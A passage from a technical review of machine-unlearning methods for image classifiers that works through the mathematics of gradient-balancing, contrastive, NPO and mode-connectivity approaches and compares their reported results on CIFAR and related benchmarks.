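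SSD and WIG can both produce forgetting with opposite rules because WIG trains the network on the retain set after editing it and SSD does not. WIG can therefore destroy shared weights, since the network relearns the lost features, which makes the method closer to partial retraining than to targeted deletion. SSD has to keep shared weights intact because it has no later step to repair them.

### Selecting directions instead of single weights

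Spectral Saliency selects patterns of change that involve a whole layer. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix into a sum of simple components:

$$G=G_f+G_r=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}$$

Each component changes how strongly the layer produces one output pattern, $u_i$, in response to one input pattern, $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ measures the component's strength. $G_r$ is the gradient of the retain loss, and $G_f$ is the gradient of a forgetting loss that falls as the network forgets, such as SalUn's loss on random labels. At every step, Bai and colleagues keep only the strongest 70% of the components in each layer.

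Their justification begins with conflict along a single component. Write $f=G_fv_i$ and $r=G_rv_i$ for the two gradients' contributions to it, so that $f+r=\sigma_iu_i$. For a small step along this component, the rates at which the two losses fall are proportional to

$$f\cdot u_i=\frac{\|f\|^2+f\cdot r}{\sigma_i},\qquad r\cdot u_i=\frac{\|r\|^2+f\cdot r}{\sigma_i}$$

As with the whole gradients in descent-ascent, the outcome depends on the angle between $f$ and $r$ and on their lengths. If the cosine of the angle is below minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, one objective gets worse whenever the other improves. For example, with lengths of 3 and 2, the limit is −0.67. At a cosine of −0.8, $f\cdot r=-4.8$ and $\sigma_i\approx1.84$, so the forgetting loss falls at a rate of 2.3 while the retain loss rises at a rate of 0.4. Any small step in this direction has the same effect,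 so avoiding it requires a different direction.

A second result links conflict to weak components. If $f$ and $r$ are large but $\sigma_i$ is small, $f$ and $r$ must point in opposing directions and mostly cancel. Discarding weak components should therefore discard many conflicts. But this link is loose. If $f$ and $r$ both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, the component is weak ($\sigma_i\approx0.63$), yet a small step along it improves both objectives slightly. If the lengths are 10 and 2 and the cosine is −0.5, the component is strong ($\sigma_i\approx9.2$) and a step along it harms retention. The method would tend to discard the harmless component and keep the harmful one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by alignment might work better, but it would require computing the two gradients separately.

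They offer a similar argument for SalUn. If a weight's combined gradient is much smaller than its two parts, the parts have opposite signs, so changing the weight helps one objective and hurts the other. That would justify leaving such weights alone. But SalUn's mask depends on the forget gradient at the original weights, not on the combined gradient, so the argument supports a related rule, not SalUn's.

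On the random tenth of CIFAR-10, adding Spectral Saliency to SalUn reduced the average gap from 1.21 to 1.10 points over five seeds. The improvement appeared with every seed, but it is tiny. The gains were larger on harder requests:

| Request, ResNet-18 | Network | Retained | Forget | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100.0 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| | SalUn | 97.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
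| | SalUn with Spectral Saliency | 94.9 | 93.1 | 89.4 |
| Random tenth of Tiny-ImageNet | Retrained | 100.0 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| | SalUn | 99.8 | 74.1 | 53.3 |
| | SalUn with Spectral Saliency | 99.8 | 56.5 | 51.3 |

When Bai and colleagues added the filter, the average gap fell from 3.9 to 3.2 points on the first request and from 7.4 to 5.4 on the second, mostly because forget accuracy moved closer to its target. Test accuracy fell by about two points on both requests, although the theory predicts that the filter should better protect retained abilities. On Tiny-ImageNet, test accuracy ended 8.6 points below retraining.

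## Tests of methods that change the training objective

Selecting which weights to edit limits where damage can occur, but training can still change those weights too much or in a harmful direction. Other methods change the training steps. Some add training that repairs retained abilities while the network forgets, some adjust the forgetting and retention gradients when they conflict, and some weaken the forgetting updates as they take effect. Most of the results again come from the researchers who proposed the methods.

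### Repairing retained abilities while forgetting

NegGrad+, or NG+ for short, is descent-ascent in its simplest form. It minimises

$$\beta L_R(\theta)-(1-\beta)L_F(\theta)$$

which is the earlier objective $J$ with $\lambda=\beta/(1-\beta)$. At $\beta=0.9$, retention counts nine times as much as forgetting. Every step needs a labelled batch from each set. Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues introduced NegGrad+ in 2023, in the same paper as their main method, SCRUB.

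SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a "teacher" and edits a second copy, the "student". For each image $x$ it measures how far the student's probabilities $p^S$ have moved from the teacher's probabilities $p^T$:

$$D(x)=\sum_k p^T_k(x)\ln\frac{p^T_k(x)}{p^S_k(x)}$$

The student should agree with the teacher on retained images and disagree with it on deleted ones, so SCRUB minimises

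$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\left[a\,D(x)+b\,\ell(x)\right]-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}D(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Kurmanji and colleagues do not optimise everything at once. They alternate passes that raise $D$ on the forget set with passes that lower the retained terms, and finish with extra passes on the retain set to repair what is left of the damage.

The teacher adds little protection. The gradient of $D$ with respect to the student's scores is $p^S-p^T$. For cross-entropy it is $p^S-y$, where $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the two gradients differ by only 0.01 on that label. Like cross-entropy, $D$ also has no upper limit. Raising $D$ is therefore almost the same as gradient ascent, and the safety of SCRUB depends mainly on the repair passes and on stopping in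 time. The student begins as a copy of the teacher, so $D$ and its gradient are both zero at the start, and forgetting can begin only after something else has moved the student. This may help explain a poor result in *How Hard Can It Be?*, where SCRUB lowered the loss on the deleted CIFAR-10 images. Another possible reason is that the experiment used the same small step size for every method.

CoUn, which Khalil and colleagues proposed in 2025, never touches the forget set. It trains on retained images with the loss $L_R+\lambda L_{CL}$, in which the second term is a contrastive loss. For each image in a batch, the method makes two randomly altered views, for example by cropping or flipping the image, and computes the network's internal features for both. If $z_n$ and $z'_n$ are the normalised features of the two views of image $n$, the contrastive loss for that image is

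$$-\ln\frac{\exp(z_n\cdot z'_n/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_n\cdot z'_j/\tau)}$$

Lowering the contrastive loss pulls the two views of one image together and pushes different images apart, including images of the same class. The temperature $\tau$ determines how the push is divided among the other images. Suppose a couch photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second view, 0.7 to another couch and 0.1 to a tank. With $\tau=0.1$, the other couch accounts for 12% of the sum and the tank for 0.03%, so nearly all of the push acts on the other couch. With $\tau=1$, their shares are 36% and 20%.

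The contrastive term therefore loosens the clusters that the network has learned. The cross-entropy term pulls retained images back into their classes, but nothing does this for deleted images, which can drift towards whichever retained images they resemble. Khalil and colleagues also try to prove that CoUn misclassifies deleted images more often than retained ones. They derive an upper limit on the error rate and show that it is higher for deleted images. A higher upper limit does not imply a higher error rate, so the evidence for this claim has to come from the experiments.

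The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 after random deletions. The last column gives the computation as a share of retraining.

| Deleted | Network | Forget | Test | Membership score | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Retrained | 75.7 | 75.6 | 48.4 | 100% |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.6 | 76.8 | 44.1 | 26% |
| | NegGrad+ | 69.9 | 75.5 | 47.7 | 28% |
| | CoUn | 78.0 | 72.9 | 47.8 | 35% |
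| Half | Retrained | 68.6 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 100% |
| | Fine-tuning | 82.6 | 74.2 | 50.6 | 27% |
| | NegGrad+ | 73.7 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 35% |
| | CoUn | 68.6 | 65.6 | 56.0 | 37% |

CoUn has the smallest average gap on both requests, 1.4 and 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 and 3.7 for NegGrad+. But CoUn's test accuracy is almost three points below the retrained model's on both requests. NegGrad+ matches the retrained model's test accuracy after the smaller request and exceeds it by 3.6 points after the larger one. The average gap counts that improvement as an error, so an owner might well prefer the NegGrad+ network despite its larger gap.

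CoUn trains on neither deleted images nor images the network has never seen, so it cannot distinguish between them. Some of its apparent forgetting is therefore a general decline in accuracy. On the smaller request, CoUn's forget accuracy is 5.6 points lower than fine-tuning's, but its test accuracy is also 3.9 points lower. Forget and test accuracy should match after a random deletion, but CoUn leaves differences of 5.1 and 3.0 points. NegGrad+ over-forgets on the smaller request, where its forget accuracy is 5.6 points below its test accuracy, but the two are within 1.7 points of each other on the larger request.

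On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone had an average gap of only 0.65 after a random tenth of the training data was deleted, which left little room for improvement. The gap was 0.58 for NegGrad+ and 0.25 for CoUn. For deletion of a random half, Khalil and colleagues list a gap of 0.90 for NegGrad+, but they appear to have compared its scores with those of the model retrained without the tenth instead of the half. Against the correct model, the gap is 3.26 for NegGrad+ and 0.40 for CoUn.

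Repair mattered more on a vision transformer. After a random tenth of CIFAR-100 was deleted, fine-tuning had a gap of 14.8 points because it left forget accuracy at 89%, compared with 61% for retraining. NegGrad+ reduced the gap to 4.0 points and CoUn to 3.8. CoUn used two thirds more computation than NegGrad+, and its test accuracy was 5.4 points below the retrained model's.

### Adjusting the step when the gradients conflict

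Every descent-ascent method combines a step that improves retention with a step that promotes forgetting. Suppose that, in two directions of weight space, the retention step is $r=(1,0)$ and the forgetting step is $f=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, both of length 1. To first order, a combined step $s$ makes progress $r\cdot s$ on retention and $f\cdot s$ on forgetting. Since $r\cdot f=-0.8$, taking the forgetting step alone would harm retention considerably.

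| Rule | Combined step | Retention progress | Forgetting progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum with forgetting doubled | (−0.6, 1.2) | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| Projected forgetting step | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Nash bargaining | (0.45, 1.34) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pivoting, lowest intensity | (0.38, 0.51) | 0.38 | 0 |
| Pivoting, highest intensity | (0, 0.63) | 0 | 0.38 |
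| Hardness-aware, forgetting of at least 0.5 | (0.12, 0.99) | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The plain sum helps both aims, but doubling the forgetting weight makes it harm retention. This agrees with the earlier condition on descent-ascent. When the cosine between the two loss gradients is 0.8, the ratio of their weighted lengths must be between 0.8 and 1.25 for the sum to help both aims, and doubling the forgetting weight sets that ratio to 2.

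Projection removes the part of the forgetting step that opposes retention. The remaining step has no first-order effect on retention and makes 36% of the full step's forgetting progress. PCGrad (2020), a well-known variant from multi-task learning, projects each step against the other and averages the results. In this example, the average is (0.18, 0.54), which has the same direction as the plain sum but is slightly shorter.

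Nash bargaining treats retention and forgetting as two parties that must agree on one step. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, choose the step of limited length that maximises the product of the two kinds of progress, $(r\cdot s)(f\cdot s)$. Lengthening $r$ or $f$ only multiplies this product by a constant, so their lengths have no influence on the best direction. That direction lies exactly halfway between them, and Wu and Harandi's solution simplifies to

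$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\cos\phi}}\left(\frac{r}{\|r\|}+\frac{f}{\|f\|}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two steps. In the example, the factor in front is $1/\sqrt{0.2}\approx2.24$.

MUNBa is therefore descent-ascent with both gradients rescaled to the same length at every step, and with longer steps when the conflict is worse. When the gradients already have equal lengths, it moves in the same direction as the plain sum, so its advantage comes when one gradient is much longer and would otherwise dominate. Wu and Harandi found that one gradient often dominated when they used a fixed-weight sum to delete random CIFAR-10 images. They also report that MUNBa kept the two contributions equal, but the formula guarantees that.

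The growing factor is risky because the combined step always has length $\sqrt2$, before multiplication by the step size, however little both aims can gain from it. At a cosine of −0.99, the progress on each aim per unit of gradient length is only 0.1, and curvature can easily cancel it. It would also be a mistake to implement the formula in the version that Wu and Harandi published at a conference in 2025, because its weight for the forgetting gradient does not satisfy the paper's own equations. In the example it would give a step of (1.59, 0.48), which makes forgetting worse. The error is probably a misprint, because the equal contributions that the paper reports require the correct weight.

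Gradient pivoting lets the owner choose the compromise, whereas bargaining picks one. Hwang and Lim start with a weighted sum of the forgetting and retention steps. Removing the part of the sum that affects forgetting leaves a step that helps only retention, and removing the part that affects retention leaves a step that helps only forgetting. Their method, CUP, rotates between these two directions according to an "unlearning intensity" $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Forgetting increases with $\gamma$ in both the formula and the results, although one passage in the paper reverses the scale. Every direction between the two helps both aims to first order. In the example, $\gamma=0.5$ gives the plain sum.

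*How Hard Can It Be?* replaces the compromise with a minimum requirement. In its method, HAMU, the owner specifies how much the forget loss must rise at each step, $Q$, and the method looks for the change in weights $d$ that does least harm to retention:

$$\min_d\ g_R\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_F\cdot d\ge Q,\quad \|d\|\le\rho$$

The limit $\rho$ on the length of the step keeps the first-order approximation reasonable. If an ordinary training step on the retain set already raises the forget loss enough, HAMU takes that step. Otherwise, it moves just far enough along the forget gradient to meet the requirement and uses the rest of the allowed length to improve retention. In the table, its step of length 1 makes exactly the required forgetting progress of 0.5 and still improves retention by 0.12.

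The same calculation shows when harm is unavoidable. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two loss gradients, a step can meet the requirement without raising the retain loss only if

$$Q\le\rho\,\|g_F\|\sin\theta$$

In the example the limit is 0.6, so a demand for 0.7 would necessarily harm retention. HAMU can stop at that point. The paper uses the dot product $g_R\cdot g_F$ to measure hardness because, for gradients of fixed length, the minimum harm to retention never falls as the dot product rises. The dot product takes far less computation than the coherence measure in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*.

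### Looking for weights where the gradients agree

Patel and Qiu leave the combination rule alone and try to steer the network towards weights where the two gradients conflict less. Their method, Learning to Unlearn while Retaining (LUR), takes a small trial step on the retain set and evaluates the forgetting loss $L_f$ at the resulting weights. For images, $L_f$ is the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set, so lowering it means forgetting. The objective is

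$$L_R(\theta)+L_f\left(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_R(\theta)\right)\approx L_R(\theta)+L_f(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_f(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_R(\theta)$$

The last term falls when the gradients point the same way, so minimising the expression favours weights at which retention training also helps the network to forget. The effect is indirect, and its strength depends on the size of the trial step. Patel and Qiu got the best results with $\alpha=0.01$. Larger values made unlearning unstable, while very small ones reduced the method to ordinary descent-ascent. They also found that the cosine between the gradients in one late layer of ResNet-18 stayed higher with the trial step than without it on both CIFAR datasets.

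### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Wu and Harandi tested MUNBa on random deletions from CIFAR-10. Patel and Qiu tested LUR on both datasets and also ran it without the trial step, which shows what that step contributes. All networks below are ResNet-18.

| Request | Network | Retained | Forget | Test | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth of CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100.0 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
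| | MUNBa | 98.1 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 13.7 | 0.97 |
| | LUR without trial step | 99.9 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 5.1 | 3.15 |
| | LUR | 99.2 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 11.9 | 0.89 |
| Half of CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 19.1 | 0 |
| | SalUn | 95.0 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 19.3 | 2.18 |
| | MUNBa | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 31.0 | 5.18 |
| | LUR | 97.2 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 14.0 | 2.62 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 100.0 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 0 |
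| | SalUn | 98.9 | 84.8 | 64.9 | 73.9 | 8.54 |
| | LUR without trial step | 88.4 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 29.4 | 15.64 |
| | LUR | 87.2 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 45.7 | 8.07 |

When forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10, MUNBa and LUR both come within a point of the retrained model on average. The difference of 0.08 between these two newer methods means little, because the choice of SalUn run or settings changes SalUn's result by more than that. Both papers list the same scores for the retrained model, but they report SalUn gaps of 1.24 and 2.15 for nominally the same request.

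Neither method beats SalUn when half of CIFAR-10 is deleted, although Patel and Qiu write that their method consistently has the lowest gap at this size. MUNBa's accuracies are about as close to retraining as SalUn's, but its average gap is larger because the membership attack classifies 31% of the deleted images as unseen, against 19% after retraining. Measured by confidence, the network has over-forgotten these images, even though its accuracy on them is nearly the same as after retraining.

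Comparing the results with and without the trial step shows that nearly all of the step's benefit comes from stronger forgetting. A step that reduced conflict would be expected to protect retained abilities. On half of CIFAR-100, the step lowers forget accuracy from 84.0% to the correct 67%, but it also lowers test accuracy by seven points and retained accuracy by one. A heavier forgetting weight might have had a similar effect. On a tenth of CIFAR-100, where the version without the trial step already forgot too much, the step narrowed the gap only from 4.28 to 3.96. LUR also prunes weights, using ratios from the earlier Scissor Hands method, so its results do not come from the objective alone.

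CUP has the clearest advantage over a fixed-weight sum, but on an easier kind of request. Hwang and Lim deleted each CIFAR-10 class in turn, with five seeds per class, and for each method reported the run whose scores came closest to the retrained model's. CUP's accuracy was 1.6% on the deleted class, 97.8% on the retained images and 91.7% on the test set. The weighted sum was worse on all three, at 2.6%, 94.6% and 88.9%. SalUn fell between the two on retained and test accuracy. Even with this favourable selection, CUP scored three points below the retrained model on test images.

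The test of HAMU used a small ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and made the deletion request harder in stages. The first request was to delete one class, and later requests replaced more and more of the forget set with random images. Measured hardness rose almost linearly with the proportion of random images (correlation 0.99). On the easiest request, ordinary descent-ascent and HAMU both lowered the retain loss while raising the forget loss. When three quarters of the forget set was random, only HAMU still made noticeable progress on one aim without harming the other. On the fully random request, the version of HAMU that enforced forgetting damaged retention, and the version that enforced retention failed to forget.

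That failure supports the theory, because no rule for combining two gradients can create a harmless direction when none exists. But the experiment measured success by how much the two losses changed, not by comparison with a retrained model, so it could not detect over-forgetting. HAMU stops when it detects harm to retention, which may not be when the network has forgotten the right amount.

### The meaning of a Pareto guarantee

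Wu and Harandi and Hwang and Lim both prove that their methods lead to a Pareto-stationary point. At such a point, no small change in the weights can improve both losses to first order. In terms of gradients, there is some number $\mu$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$\mu\nabla L_R+(1-\mu)\nabla L_f=0$$

This condition is useful for describing when to stop trading one loss against the other, but it is a weak guarantee of successful unlearning because very different networks satisfy it. If the original model fits the retained images perfectly and its retain gradient is zero, then $\mu=1$ satisfies the equation before unlearning begins. The retrained model can satisfy it in the same way. A ruined network can also satisfy it if its final features are zero for every image, all the units that produce them are switched off, and it always outputs the class frequencies of the retain set. On CIFAR-100,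 that network would be right about 1% of the time.

The condition also ranks networks by their losses and sets no target for the forget set. With descent-ascent, a higher loss on deleted images always counts as an improvement, so a network that has forgotten far too much can be on the Pareto frontier for the two losses while a network close to the retrained model is not. If the forget and retain data are identical, every network is Pareto-stationary.

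MUNBa's proof also guarantees that neither loss ever rises during training. This guarantee requires exact gradients over both sets and a step size small enough for the curvature of the loss. In practice, the method estimates gradients from batches, and nobody knows the right limit on the step size. After MUNBa unlearned half of CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the retained images was 95.3%. The original model labels nearly all of those images correctly, so the retain loss had almost certainly risen.

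Both proofs also make assumptions about the losses that image classifiers violate. Wu and Harandi assume that each loss has a lower limit, but the negative cross-entropy that descent-ascent minimises has none. They then conclude that the combined step shrinks to zero, although an earlier line of their proof fixes its length at $\sqrt2$. Hwang and Lim assume that the networks with losses no higher than the starting ones form a bounded region of weight space. But in a network with ReLU units, multiplying all the weights leading into a unit by 1,000 and dividing those leading out of it by 1,000 leaves the outputs unchanged, so the region is unbounded. The methods can still work, but their success on CIFAR is an experimental finding that the theorems do not explain.

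### Weakening the forgetting force

Balancing two gradients controls the direction of a step, while gradient ascent also has no natural end. Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, makes the forgetting force fade as the network forgets. Let $p$ be the probability that the edited network gives to the correct answer, $p_0$ the probability that the original gave it, and $q=p/p_0$. The NPO loss for one example is

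$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+q^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant, unrelated to the weight in NegGrad+. Since $\nabla q^\beta=\beta q^\beta\nabla\ln p$, its gradient is

$$\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}\,\nabla\ln p$$

Gradient ascent gives $\nabla\ln p$ a constant weight of 1. The NPO weight also starts at 1, because $q=1$ in the original network, but falls towards zero as $p$ falls. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 0.67 when $p$ has halved and 0.18 when $p$ has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

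To see how much this slows the divergence, suppose that $\nabla\ln p$ keeps a length of 1 and that the steps are very small. Under gradient ascent, raising the loss by $u$ takes time $u$. Under NPO, the loss rises at a rate of $2/(1+e^{\beta u})$, so the time is

$$t=\tfrac12\left(u+\frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta}\right)$$

Gradient ascent takes 20 units of time to raise the loss by 20, while NPO takes about 240 million if $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO takes only 42 units for the same rise, but about 110,000 for a rise of 100. The slowdown is exponential for any positive $\beta$, but a smaller $\beta$ lets the loss rise further before the slowdown matters. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula gives $t=u$ and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

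A value of $\beta$ that works for text may not suit images. For text, $p$ is the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If each of 100 word fragments becomes 10% less likely, $q$ falls to 0.00003, and with $\beta=0.1$ the weight falls to about 0.5. With the same $\beta$, a 10% fall in the probability of one image label leaves the weight at 0.99, which would barely slow the image network's unlearning.

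Zhang and colleagues originally tested NPO on language models using TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Gradient ascent often reduced the model to gibberish, while NPO combined with training on retained data gave more sensible answers. It was also the first approach to produce reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

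Slower divergence gives the owner more time to stop training but does not show when to stop. NPO's loss keeps falling until $p$ reaches zero, whereas a retrained classifier may give most randomly deleted images a high $p$. NPO alone also does not use the retain set, so a slow step can still reduce accuracy on retained images that depend on the same features.

Another approach is to leave the loss alone and limit how far the weights can move. *Stable Forgetting* proposes this under the name Bounded Parameter-Efficient Unlearning. It uses an adapter, which keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. An ordinary adapter can still grow without limit, so the method passes the correction through a bounded function $\varphi$,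 such as a sine:

$$W=W_0+\varphi(BA)$$

If $\varphi$ never exceeds $M$ in size, no weight can move by more than $M$, however long the ascent continues. In the paper's tests on language models, this made descent-ascent more stable. However, small changes to many weights can still add up to a large change in the network's behaviour, so the bound does not guarantee that retained accuracy survives. Even with $M=0.01$, a unit with 768 inputs between −1 and 1 can change its output by up to 7.68, and later layers may amplify the change. The owner also has to merge the correction into the weights before releasing the network, because anyone able to remove a separate adapter would recover the original model.

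### Choosing from a path of networks

Yingdan Shi and Ren Wang proposed Mode Connectivity Unlearning (MCU) in 2025. Each run of MCU produces a continuous path of networks, rather than the single network that the methods above produce. MCU relies on an earlier finding that a curve through weight space can often join two trained networks without crossing a region of high loss, even when the straight line between them crosses one.

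One end of the path is the original model $\theta_0$, and the other is a network $\theta_1$ that some other method has already unlearned. A third set of weights, $\theta_c$, bends the curve between them:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_0+2t(1-t)\theta_c+t^2\theta_1$$

Each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a network on the curve. At $t = 1/2$, for example, the weights are a quarter $\theta_0$, half $\theta_c$ and a quarter $\theta_1$. Each training step picks a random $t$, computes the retain and forget losses for that network, and adjusts only $\theta_c$. The aim is for the networks along the curve to forget while keeping their retained accuracy. The owner then tests several values of $t$ and keeps the best network.

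This addresses a practical weakness of descent-ascent, in which a run may go quickly from forgetting too little to forgetting too much. Once the path is finished, the owner can move back and forth along it without training again, whereas CUP needs a new run for every value of $\gamma$. But the path only supplies candidate models, and the owner has no retrained model to help choose among them. For a random request, the owner can use accuracy on held-out images as the target instead.

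### Compute, retained data and settings

The table leaves out step size and duration, which every method needs. The percentages are computation or running time relative to retraining in the same paper.

| Method | Retained data | Other settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | A labelled batch per step | Retention weight | 28% (tenth of CIFAR-100) |
| SCRUB | Labelled batches and the teacher's outputs | Two loss weights, order of passes | Extra computation for the teacher |
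| CoUn | Two views of each labelled image | Contrastive weight, temperature, image alterations | 35% (tenth of CIFAR-100) |
| MUNBa | A labelled batch per step | None | 7% (tenth of CIFAR-10) |
| LUR | A labelled batch per step | Trial step, pruning ratio | 5% slower than SalUn (tenth of CIFAR-10) |
| CUP | A labelled batch per step | Intensity, loss weights | 0.6% (one CIFAR-10 class) |
| HAMU | A labelled batch per step | Required forgetting or retention | Two gradients per step |
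| NPO | None, unless combined with a retain loss | $\beta$ | One gradient per step, plus the original's outputs |
| Bounded adapters | A labelled batch per step | Bound, adapter size | Few trainable weights |
| MCU | Labelled batches | End network, point on the path | Another unlearning run, then the path |

The percentages depend heavily on how long each team chose to train. Khalil and colleagues allowed every method up to 50 passes, while Wu and Harandi list ten or five for most of theirs. Wu and Harandi's timings give a fairer comparison because they ran all the methods under one set-up. MUNBa took 3.2 minutes, SalUn 3.1 and fine-tuning 2.7, compared with 43 for retraining. Balancing the gradients therefore adds little to the running time, and Wu and Harandi suggest recalculating the balance only at some steps to save more time.

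Searching for good settings can take more computation than the unlearning itself. One run of NegGrad+ takes 28% of the computation of retraining, so four attempts take more than training a new network from scratch. MUNBa has the advantage of the fewest settings, but its results still depend on step size, duration and a batch large enough to give reliable gradients. CoUn has more settings to tune, and Khalil and colleagues found that a poor choice of contrastive weight, temperature or image alterations noticeably worsened its match with retraining.

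The data an owner still has may determine the choice of method before accuracy or compute does. CoUn is the only method in the table that an owner can use after erasing the images to be forgotten, but it needs the retained ones. An owner who has kept only the images to be forgotten can run NPO without its retention term, but nothing would then repair the damage to the network's other abilities. Wu and Harandi suggest that other images, real or synthetic, could replace a missing retain set. The retention gradient would then protect whichever abilities those images exercise.

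## Independent comparisons across methods, datasets and seeds

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Other teams have compared existing methods without proposing a new one. Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods in more than 50,000 unlearning runs. They used five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and UTKFace (faces labelled by age). They trained two networks of about 11 million weights each, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer called TinyViT. They used only ResNet-18 on UTKFace, which leaves nine pairs of dataset and network.

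The data to be forgotten was always a random tenth of the training set. After the 300-trial search for settings, each method ran on ten original models that differed in their random starting weights. All ten had to forget the same images, so the results don't show how much depends on which images are drawn.

### Eighteen methods with tuned settings

Many methods score within a point of each other, and a plain ranking would exaggerate such differences. Cadet and colleagues therefore use a clustering algorithm to sort the scores in each pair into best, average and worst groups. A method goes into a fourth group, "failed", unless it yields a usable network from all ten original models. They then rank the methods by how often each is in the best group, using the other groups to break ties. The table gives these counts for some methods.

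| Method | Best group: Retention Deviation | Best group: indiscernibility | Failed | On Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution Transpose | 7 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Influence unlearning | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
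| Fisher forgetting | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Masked Small Gradients performs consistently well and ties for first place on both measures, but it is never on the Pareto frontier.

Methods are grouped relative to the others tested on the same dataset and network, so a method's group is a poor measure of how much damage it did. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, gradient ascent had a Retention Deviation of 1.61, so much worse than the other methods that it formed the worst group alone. Masked Small Gradients lost 17 points of test accuracy there and was still grouped as average. On FashionMNIST with the same network, the worst group had a mean deviation of 0.08, which would have been low enough for the best group on CIFAR-100.

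### Collapse after 300 trials

Even with careful tuning, gradient ascent sharply reduced the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 98% to 34% on the retained images and from 56% to 24% on the test images. On the face images, test accuracy fell from 76% to 40%.

The rule for choosing settings probably contributed to this. The search gave each of the three accuracy gaps a weight of a third and the membership attacker's advantage over guessing a weight of 1. On the reported test figures, the collapsed CIFAR-100 network scores about 0.40 for the accuracy gaps plus 0.10 for the attacker's advantage, or 0.50. The untouched original scores about 0.15 + 0.47 = 0.62, which is worse. A gentler ascent run would have kept more accuracy, but a run that barely changed the network would have scored worse than the collapsed network.

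A model can also collapse without gradient ascent. One method freezes the early layers and continues training the last few on the retain set. With TinyViT on CIFAR-100, it reduced retained accuracy from 87% to 24% and test accuracy from 61% to 18%. NegGrad+ avoided collapse with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 but still lost nine percentage points of retained accuracy and seven of test accuracy.

Fisher forgetting failed in all nine pairs and influence unlearning in six. Cadet and colleagues do not say how each run failed, so these counts may include numerical errors as well as ruined networks. In the three pairs where influence unlearning produced ten usable networks, the networks had hardly changed. On the face images, for example, they still labelled 100% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 75% after retraining.

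### Why fine-tuning and resetting did well

Fine-tuning's first place on Retention Deviation is surprising because it usually forgets too little in papers that propose new unlearning methods. Here the search could choose a longer or more aggressive run, and fine-tuning also benefited because the original models had not fully fit their training data. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the original model labelled only 96% of its training images correctly, while the retrained model reached 100%. With TinyViT on CIFAR-100, the figures were 87% and 100%. Part of the gap between the original and retrained models was therefore unrelated to deletion, and any method that kept training on the retain set could close that part.

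Masked Small Gradients first combines the gradients for descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. It randomly reinitializes the convolutional weights with the smallest combined gradients, then trains on the retained images while limiting changes to the other weights. Because the two sets' gradients are combined with opposite signs, they cancel where they are similar. The method therefore resets weights that affect both sets in the same way, much as WIG does, along with weights that matter little to either set.

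Convolution Transpose swaps the rows and columns of the weights in the convolutional layers, then trains the network on the retain set. It does not use the forget set. The swap keeps the weights' values but puts most of them in the wrong place, so the network has to relearn much of what it knew. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the method reached 99% retained, 53% forget and 53% test accuracy. All three were within two points of the retrained model's, and the method took about a twelfth as long as retraining. On CIFAR-10, however, its test accuracy was 81%, against 87% for the retrained model.

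Both methods also withstood U-LiRA, the stronger membership attack, in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment. Their privacy results seem to come from destroying a lot of information and then relearning what the retain set can supply, not from finding the weights that hold the deleted images.

### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

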